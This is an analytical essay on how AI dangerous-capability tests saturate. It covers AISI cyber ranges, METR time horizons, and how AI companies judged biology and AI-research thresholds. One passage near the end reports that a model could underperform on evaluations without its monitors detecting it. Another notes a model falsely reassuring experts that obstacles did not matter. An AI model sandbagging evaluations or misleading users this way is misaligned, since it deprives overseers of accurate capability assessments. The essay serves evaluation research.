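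The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

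The people who built the test had therefore overestimated the distance to the next step. The new results also give only lower bounds on the true success rates on this network, about 78% for 12 successes in 12 runs and about 76% for 11 in 11. They can't show whether either model would have managed a network twice as hard, or which of the two is better. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

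A jump from 0% to 100% on one network need not mean an enormous leap in ability. One network is more like a single task whose success rate rises steeply with ability than like a suite of tasks. Once a model is good enough to find a way through, it may find one nearly every time, so a moderate gain could produce the whole jump. AISI describes the results since April as a rapid advance. Breaking into a hardened network at all is stronger evidence for that description than succeeding on every attempt.

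The conditions of the test also limit what the pass implies about real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI nevertheless said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its Critical threshold. The results add a hardened network to the browser and operating system that Astra had already attacked successfully, but it would take a different test to show how the models would do against defenders who notice the attack and respond.

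At least one hacking test is still far from its ceiling. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 private exercises with flaws in websites and similar services, without giving them source code or hints. On November 25, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved. A model gets credit only if it proves all four stages of an exercise, which keeps scores low, much as the all-or-nothing rule does in the virology test. None of the top five was a Mythos or Astra model, so 22 is not an upper limit on what the strongest models can do.

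## METR's time horizon measure as models outgrew its tasks

METR uses hours of human labour to measure how well AI models do software work, and many people rely on its chart of the results to judge how fast AI is progressing. Although this unit, unlike a percentage, has no maximum, the best models outgrew the tasks behind the chart during 2026, and METR then added harder ones. METR's record therefore lets readers separate the effect of changing the unit from the effect of changing the tasks.

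### From task results to hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures the tasks' difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR pays specialists to do the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. To these results METR fits the logistic curve of item response theory, with human time standing in for difficulty:

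chance of success = L(slope × (ln horizon − ln task length)).

METR fits a horizon and a slope for each model separately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6. With these values, the logistic curve gives the model a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

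A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which was about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result. Requiring near-perfect reliability creates the same difficulties as setting a threshold near a benchmark's ceiling, even when the result is in hours.

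### Why an unlimited scale still runs out

The formula can produce a time horizon of a thousand hours, but the suite METR used in early 2026 had only short tasks by comparison. Of its 228 tasks, the shortest took a person about a second, and none took more than 30 hours.

A model's horizon is also closely tied to its overall percentage score. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), an essay by the blogger shash42, recovered the exponential trend in horizons from each model's overall accuracy alone, assuming the same slope for all models. A commenter on the essay gave raw scores of 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

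A METR researcher replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, since other curves produce it too. It arises because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores rise at a roughly steady rate. This is a good defence, but it holds only while there are tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon.

If task lengths were spread evenly across the nearly 17 doublings from one second to 30 hours, and every model had a slope of 0.6, doubling a model's horizon would add about 5 percentage points to its score near 1 hour, 4 points near 12 hours and 2 points near 100 hours. METR's chart would show all three doublings as steps of the same height, although the last would reflect less than half as large a change in score as the first.

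### From five hours to the 16-hour limit

When METR first measured Opus 4.5, in December 2025, only 14 tasks in its suite took people eight hours or more. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 21 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, raised the number of such tasks to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours. Since the model and the unit were unchanged, the gain in precision came mostly from the added tasks.

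The new tasks differed somewhat from the old ones. With them, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them.

Opus 4.6 came next, with a first published horizon of about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On March 3, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had mistakenly penalized steep slopes. The penalty made every curve a little too flat and raised the strongest models' horizons by up to a quarter. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

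That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. It is also lopsided, with a lower limit a little under half the estimate and an upper limit more than five times the estimate and over twice the length of the longest task. Opus 4.6 had passed too many tasks of a few hours for its horizon to be much lower, but the suite had hardly any tasks hard enough to rule out a much higher one. Cotra counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

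On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also noted there that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The limit is well below 30 hours because a tester needs enough tasks longer than a model's horizon to see where the model begins to fail.

### How far one estimate could move

In March 2026, METR published Alexander Barry's analysis of how much the horizons depend on choices that an analyst could reasonably make differently. Barry focused on Opus 4.6, the strongest model measured at the time.

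| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes removed | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour figure is the strangest, because deleting failures improves the model's record yet lowers its horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that take humans only a few minutes, where a steep curve predicts almost certain success. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance, one failure counts ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure at even odds. The fitting procedure accommodates such failures by flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those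 failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to 9 while the 80% horizon rises to over two hours.

The private-task figure depends on even fewer results. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 solved four of those five in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 solved the same four in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions, so the improvement was probably real. Even so, a few tasks of one kind accounted for most of the difference between 7 hours and 12.

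Errors in the human times also inflate the top of the scale. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four, so the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates. Barry simulated adding more noise and extrapolated back to zero noise, which lowered the horizon by 36%. The method is very uncertain, since adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

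The estimates for most other models moved much less. A model with a one-hour horizon has many tasks on either side of that length, and its successes on the shorter ones and failures on the longer ones locate the 50% point directly, so curves of quite different shapes cross 50% at about the same place. For a model near the edge of the suite, few tasks are longer than its horizon, so the estimate depends on a slope learned from shorter tasks. Any change in that slope moves the estimate a long way. Removing the failures on short tasks, for example, substantially lowered the estimate only for Opus 4.6.

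Barry points out that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside the published interval, and considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistics. Both points are fair, but the 12-hour estimate was probably too high, because all the alternatives in the table lower it and the version with one slope for all models best predicted results held back from the fit.

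### Whether the trend is sounder than the readings

The estimated pace of growth is much more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical specialists. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon together without changing the slope of the trend. The slope would be affected if METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

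Forecasting when models will cross a threshold set in hours requires an accurate estimate of their current time horizon as well as a sound trend. A difference of a factor of 2.3 in that estimate is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months it moves the forecast crossing date by more than four months, even if the doubling time is exactly right.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty varies with length from METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30, while outside that range difficulty rose with length much as METR had assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier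 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their version predicted held-back results better than the standard one on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided.

That agreement offers limited reassurance because all the curves compared rely on the same few long tasks and use one slope for every model. They therefore assume that the strongest model's success falls off with task length at the same rate as every other model's. Running each task several times adds less information than independent attempts would, since 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than those in the suite could follow another flat stretch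 or an unusually steep one. No reanalysis of the old results can settle which, so someone would have to build longer tasks to find out.

Their work also supports METR's chart. They estimated a single general ability for each model without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of the models' relative ability at these tasks, even where the number of hours is doubtful.

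### A forecast into the unmeasured range

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end, but Cotra gave a median of 24 because progress seemed to have sped up recently. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentile estimates were 15 and 40 hours.

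Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Cotra didn't treat the 12-hour figure as exact, and also relied on the long tasks Opus 4.6 had solved and on reports of AI agents finishing precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

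The new reading didn't allow a much narrower forecast than the old one. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about fivefold in ten months. Starting from 12 hours, it would reach 60 hours by the end of the year, but starting from the two ends of the interval, it would reach 27 or 330 hours. A developer whose threshold was a 40-hour horizon would have learned very little from this about whether models would cross it in 2026.

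Cotra also doubted that the unit would keep its meaning at such lengths. Ten people can't usefully share the work of debugging one simple bug, but they can usually divide a month-long project and work on the pieces in parallel. METR excludes the extreme case, treating a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Large software projects lie in between. If they are mostly bundles of shorter jobs, a model that can reliably do 80 hours' work might be able to do 800 with good record-keeping. Measured horizons would then rise sharply without a matching rise in skill. Cotra concluded that this made it very hard to put an upper limit on software ability by the end of the year, but expected the splitting to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

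### What the longer tasks showed

METR published results from a new set of longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. In May, METR could say only that the best model's time horizon was above 16 hours. The much longer tasks in the new set let it measure models beyond that point in the same unit.

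The new measurements still have weaknesses. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and Barry found that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of several. Timing people instead is slow and, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, could cost over a million dollars for 50 tasks of 32 hours each.

New tasks that take humans an hour may also be harder or easier for models than old tasks that take as long. Nguyen and Fithian had warned that this could happen, and METR's January update had already changed the same models' time horizons by up to 57%.

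A work week falls between Cotra's two forecasts, above the January median of 24 hours and far below the March guess of over 100. At the reported pace, horizons would grow by about 30% between the November update and the end of the year, still well short of 100 hours. This comparison is rough because "about a work week" is imprecise and Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like those in the old suite. But Cotra seems to have raised the forecast too much, though in the right direction, partly in response to a measurement at the very top of that suite's range.

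Longer tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what researchers do, especially work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new tests of such work. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

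The gap may be large in ordinary work too. Faisal reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam estimated horizons on real tasks from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, Naam got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He found that extrapolating METR's chart gives figures 41 and 33 times higher. Adding 100-hour tasks of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, because it comes from the type of task rather than its length.

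METR has few judgement tasks so far, and METR researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". In November, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show progress but are too coarse to calculate a doubling time from.

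## How AI companies have judged thresholds after their tests saturated

Until early 2025, AI companies mostly argued that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to do anything very dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how low scores on biology tests supported that argument, and why researchers expected it to fail. LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about faulty laboratory instructions, while experts with internet access scored about 79%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

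The prediction was half right. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer argue that their best models fall short of the lower of their biology thresholds, and they apply safeguards instead. Anthropic still argues that its models fall short of the next threshold up, but few of its test scores could now show otherwise.

### OpenAI's o3

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That ability defines OpenAI's High level, so the company left o3 below High.

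One reasonable argument for that conclusion is that the High threshold concerns help to novices, and a question-and-answer test doesn't involve novices. A model might correctly diagnose a failed experiment but be unable to coach a beginner through the next one, so beating experts on such questions doesn't establish the capability.

But the results didn't rule out the capability either, and OpenAI didn't explain why it had done so. "On the cusp" places the model below the threshold but close to it, yet scores like these fit a model well past the threshold about as well as one just below it. Critics complained at the time that OpenAI hadn't given its reasoning or said what result would have changed its mind.

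Under OpenAI's later rule, which treats a capability it can't rule out as a threshold crossed, the published results for o3 look like a crossing. The company raised its biology rating to High later in 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies that rating to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest. (A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.)

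### Claude Opus 4 and the wording of a precaution

Anthropic took the more cautious course a month after o3. According to IntuitionLabs, it activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025 alongside Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's position was that Opus 4 might be able to help people make biological weapons, and that it was applying the safeguards without having determined whether the model could.

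In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold it now calls CB-1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Sixteen months and several stronger models after Opus 4, Anthropic still has not said when its models crossed this threshold.

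The wording also varies within the Mythos 5.1 card. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the main text, it treats such models "conservatively" as having them. After presenting the automated test results, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, which is the wording that best fits the test evidence.

Although Anthropic applied safeguards early, it still had to decide which models needed them. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time as Opus 4 and didn't apply ASL-3 to it because it judged Sonnet 4 to be below the "thresholds of concern". Anthropic published scores and thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests it had based the decision on. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4.

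A comparison with Opus 4 would have settled the question only if Anthropic had already cleared Opus 4. Anthropic had declined to do so in 2025, so a somewhat weaker model could also have been over the threshold. The same argument worked better a year later. Anthropic (2026) cleared Claude Sonnet 5 on automated AI research because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, and Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5 to be under that threshold. The conclusion about Sonnet 5 is therefore only as reliable as the one about Mythos 5.

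### Biology scores in the 2026 cards

Both companies still publish numerical thresholds for biology. The table shows them for Mythos 5.1 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was also released in September 2026. Where Astra has two scores, the higher one counts refusals as successes. The last column gives nominal ceilings because most of the effective ceilings are unknown.

| Test | Model | Threshold score | Model's score | Highest possible |
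|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Mythos 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Long virology task 2 | Mythos 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mythos 5.1 | 22.1% | 58% | 100% |
| Evading DNA screening | Mythos 5.1 | 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| RNA prediction | Mythos 5.1 | 75th percentile of 57 people | above the 90th percentile | perfect correlation |
| Virus-shell prediction | Mythos 5.1 | score of an existing protein model | above it | 1 |
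| Tacit knowledge | Astra | 80% | 63.3% or 90% | 100% |
| ProtocolQA | Astra | 54% | 41.4% or 45.4% | 100% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Astra | 36.4% | 48.4% or 63.5% | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Astra | 31% | 55.8% | 100% |

The first four tests concern CB-1, and the RNA and virus-shell tests concern the next threshold, CB-2. OpenAI's four tests concern its High level.

On the same virology test, Anthropic uses the experts' average as its cutoff and OpenAI uses roughly the 80th percentile. The choice makes no difference for these models, because both score far above either cutoff.

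Anthropic recently updated the software that runs this test. With the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. With the new one, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful for CB-1, and it is right, because all four scores are well above the 22.1% line. But Anthropic can no longer use the test to rank its best models. If the line were at 57%, which of the two had crossed it would depend on the software version.

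The DNA-screening test has the opposite problem. The model has to design DNA fragments that would pass DNA suppliers' order checks and still assemble into a working product. Anthropic defines two levels of concern, and even the "low" one requires the model to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method, so the threshold is the nominal maximum score. A model that succeeded 90% of the time on each pathogen would succeed on all ten in only about 35% of single runs.

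The automatic grader isn't accurate enough for such a high threshold. Anthropic says it may fail some valid designs and pass others that wouldn't work biologically. If it rejected every workable design for even one pathogen, a model that submitted only workable designs could not reach even the low level of concern. Mythos 5.1 is far below the threshold, having succeeded on one pathogen out of ten, but Anthropic gives that result little weight and plans to retire the test.

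### Deciding on the next biology threshold

A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now holds back the development of new chemical and biological weapons, so that a well-funded team could do the work without recruiting one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold, although it scored above cutoffs on both of the automated tests meant to give early signs of the capability.

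Anthropic ran these tests with the company Dyno Therapeutics on unpublished data. In the first, the model gets RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others, and then designs new sequences to score as high as possible. Anthropic set one threshold at the 75th percentile of the 57 people who had taken the test and another at the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. Anthropic concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" at this kind of work. In the second test, the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble properly. Mythos 5.1 did better than a specialised protein model while using only its own knowledge.

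Anthropic calls these tests "necessary but insufficient", so passing them is compatible with the company's conclusion. Failing them would have helped rule out CB-2, but after a pass the answer depends on other evidence, which here comes from people.

Experts in biology and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. But the threshold begins roughly at the top of the scale, and the three chemists' ratings covered most of the scale, so a different panel could easily have included someone who rated the model higher.

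An exercise run by Frontier Design Group fits the conclusion less well. It paired five biologists with experts in using AI models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. The two teams that included plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders couldn't reliably tell specialist plans from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap" in this scenario, while specialists keep a modest edge.

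CB-2 is about replacing specialists, so this result is weak evidence against the conclusion. The exercise had only five teams, and the problem was a defensive one. Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how a generalist with the model compares with a specialist without it. But Anthropic doesn't say how small the specialists' edge would have to become before it changed its conclusion.

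Anthropic's best argument that the model can't replace a specialist comes from the model's mistakes, which are direct evidence and stronger than any of the scores. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors in scaling, yields and doses that turned out to be guesses, and misreported conclusions from real papers. The model also reassured people that obstacles didn't matter until somebody challenged it. If only a specialist can catch such errors, a team using the model still needs a specialist.

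Anthropic points out one weakness in this evidence. The reviewers generally used an earlier version of the model, trained not to refuse, and Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the released one. If so, poor performance by the earlier version is weaker evidence about the released model.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, follows the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its results from another 16-hour exercise. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both measures can still register further progress, unlike most of the automated tests. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, which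 the quoted results don't specify.

### A survey of 16 researchers

The threshold for automated AI research is even harder to judge, because Anthropic's tests for it saturated earlier. When the company assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the tests were mostly saturated, so it relied on a survey of its staff. The model would stay below the threshold if a majority thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority also thought it sped up their work less than threefold.

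Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a model could meet that condition and still have a good chance of being past the threshold. If a quarter of the staff thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that alone would be substantial evidence that it could. Under the majority rule, the company could clear the model even if 7 of 16 researchers thought it could do the job.

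Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, saturated the tests. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and all 16 said no. Their agreement offers some reassurance. If the 16 were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of their colleagues would have said yes.

That calculation puts a limit on how many people hold an opinion but doesn't measure how likely the opinion is to be wrong. All 16 could share a mistake, for instance if none of them had used the model long enough to learn how to get the best from it. For the earlier survey, Greenblatt suggested, among other things, making sure that respondents had had access for more than a week or two, publishing the exact questions, and lowering the threshold. Outsiders may also distrust a survey in which a company's own employees decide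 whether its new model needs more safeguards.

Still, these people do the job themselves, and daily use can expose failures that no fixed test contains, so their opinion is probably better evidence than another perfect score. Its main defect for forecasting is that yes-or-no answers have almost no range. Sixteen answers of "no" set an upper limit on the model's ability, but they don't show whether the answer will change in three months or three years, just as a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test.

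METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's wider argument from that February that Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR, which had also seen non-public material, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

### Automated AI research without a test score

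Anthropic has since stopped running its automated AI-research tests for this purpose because, according to the Mythos 5.1 card, recent models have passed the highest human baselines on many of them. The table shows what replaced the tests.

| Model | Evidence | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Staff survey | Majority view on a junior researcher's job, and on a threefold speed-up | Below the line |
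| Opus 4.6 | Survey of 16 researchers | An entry-level researcher's job | All said no |
| Mythos 5 | METR's 38 hardest software tasks | None | No upper bound found |
| Sonnet 5 | Comparison with Mythos 5 | Mythos 5's scores | Lower on every automated test |
| Mythos 5.1 | Pace of Anthropic's AI progress | Sustained doubling caused by AI | Not observed |
| Mythos 5.1 | Staff's daily use of the model | Replacing all research staff | "Not close" |

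Each time, the company concluded that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI likewise found that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its High level for AI self-improvement.

In June, METR (2026) ran its 38 tasks on Mythos 5 as a quick way to find an upper limit on the model's ability, but didn't find one. It noted that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find a limit through capability testing alone. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on the model's poor choices on a more open-ended research task, the general trend and a little extra information from Anthropic.

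For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the model scores 162 with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as expected for a model near the top of the available tests. Anthropic places the model on roughly the same trend as its other releases since Claude Mythos Preview and sees no further acceleration. But the index has no threshold score, so being on trend doesn't show whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

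The only number still used in the decision is a doubling of the pace of progress. Unlike a test score, the pace has no upper limit, and it is close to what people fear. But the company has to observe the faster pace for some time before calling the doubling "sustained", so it can only confirm the doubling after it has happened. It also has to work out how much of the change is due to AI, using internal data that outsiders mostly can't see. Anthropic redacted many of these measures from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it acknowledges that it is less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests have saturated and it sees early signs of possible acceleration.

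METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Mowshowitz disputed the decision to classify it as below the AI-research threshold, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three.

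A model crosses Anthropic's threshold by either replacing the research staff or dramatically accelerating progress. Another METR finding seems to favour Anthropic on the first condition. In observations dated September 23, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. One can agree with METR on this and with Mowshowitz on the second condition. METR's tests don't settle the matter, and METR (2026) had said that it did not intend its work on Claude Opus 5.5 as a check on compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold.

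Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. The survey on Opus 4.6 was about one entry-level job, while the condition for Mythos 5.1 was replacing every research scientist and engineer at the company. A model could do the entry-level job and still be far from replacing all of them. There may be good reasons for the change, but a forecast of when models will cross the old threshold doesn't apply to the new one.

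### What result would have changed the conclusion

The critics' main complaint applies to all three large developers. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biological and related fields because it didn't "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Apart from open-ended testing by experts, Google shared results from six multiple-choice tests, but it gave no human scores for comparison and didn't say what result would have mattered. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its LAB-Bench evaluation was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on the same evaluation, without mentioning the earlier warning.

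If a company would have reached the same conclusion whatever the score, the score isn't evidence for the conclusion. Readers can check for this only if the company commits beforehand to which scores would change its conclusion.

The Mythos 5.1 card contains an example from outside biology and AI research. Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without refusals could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored in the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are fair reasons to doubt a high score, but if Anthropic would have accepted a low score as reassuring, it could never have concluded from this test that the model had crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's rule, an inconclusive result like this would count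 as a crossing unless other evidence ruled the capability out.

Critics also doubt the low scores. On part of RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6, though Anthropic noted that the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only AI-research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating the result to allow several attempts. More recently, OpenAI reported in the card for Astra that the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that the model tends to do this, but the ability alone makes a low score less conclusive.

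Greenblatt thought Anthropic was very likely right that Opus 4.5 was below the relevant thresholds for AI research, biology and hacking, but would have been much less sure from the model's card alone. In biology, the case depended mostly on a trial of how much the model's text helped people, and the result was extremely close to the cutoff. Greenblatt's confidence came largely from assuming that Opus 4.5 was a modest step up from earlier models, from METR's time horizons, and from guesses about how Anthropic had run its evaluations.

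I think that is the fairest verdict on most of the decisions described here, and it is less comforting than it sounds.

The same is arguably true of most of the decisions since. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that a new model is only a modest step up from the last, because a saturated test can't reveal a large one. One reader replied to Greenblatt that Opus 4.5 had plausibly received much more reinforcement learning than its predecessors, which would make that assumption less safe. Greenblatt also suggested that Anthropic could admit that good evaluation had become too hard and that it was making its best guess. In later system cards, Anthropic comes closer to this by openly stating that it is less confident.

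Anthropic says it relies on judgement because automated tests are short and bounded, so they can miss general improvements that make research more productive. It says the tests also can't capture how hard it is, even for experienced researchers, to get the most out of a model. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model is over or under a threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic has good reasons not to let one score decide, but they don't explain why a company can't state in advance which combination of results would be decisive, such as a first rating of 4 from an expert or a feasibility score above 5 out of 10.

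### Where early safeguards help

A company can reply that if it applies safeguards before its models become dangerous, it doesn't need to know exactly when they cross the threshold.

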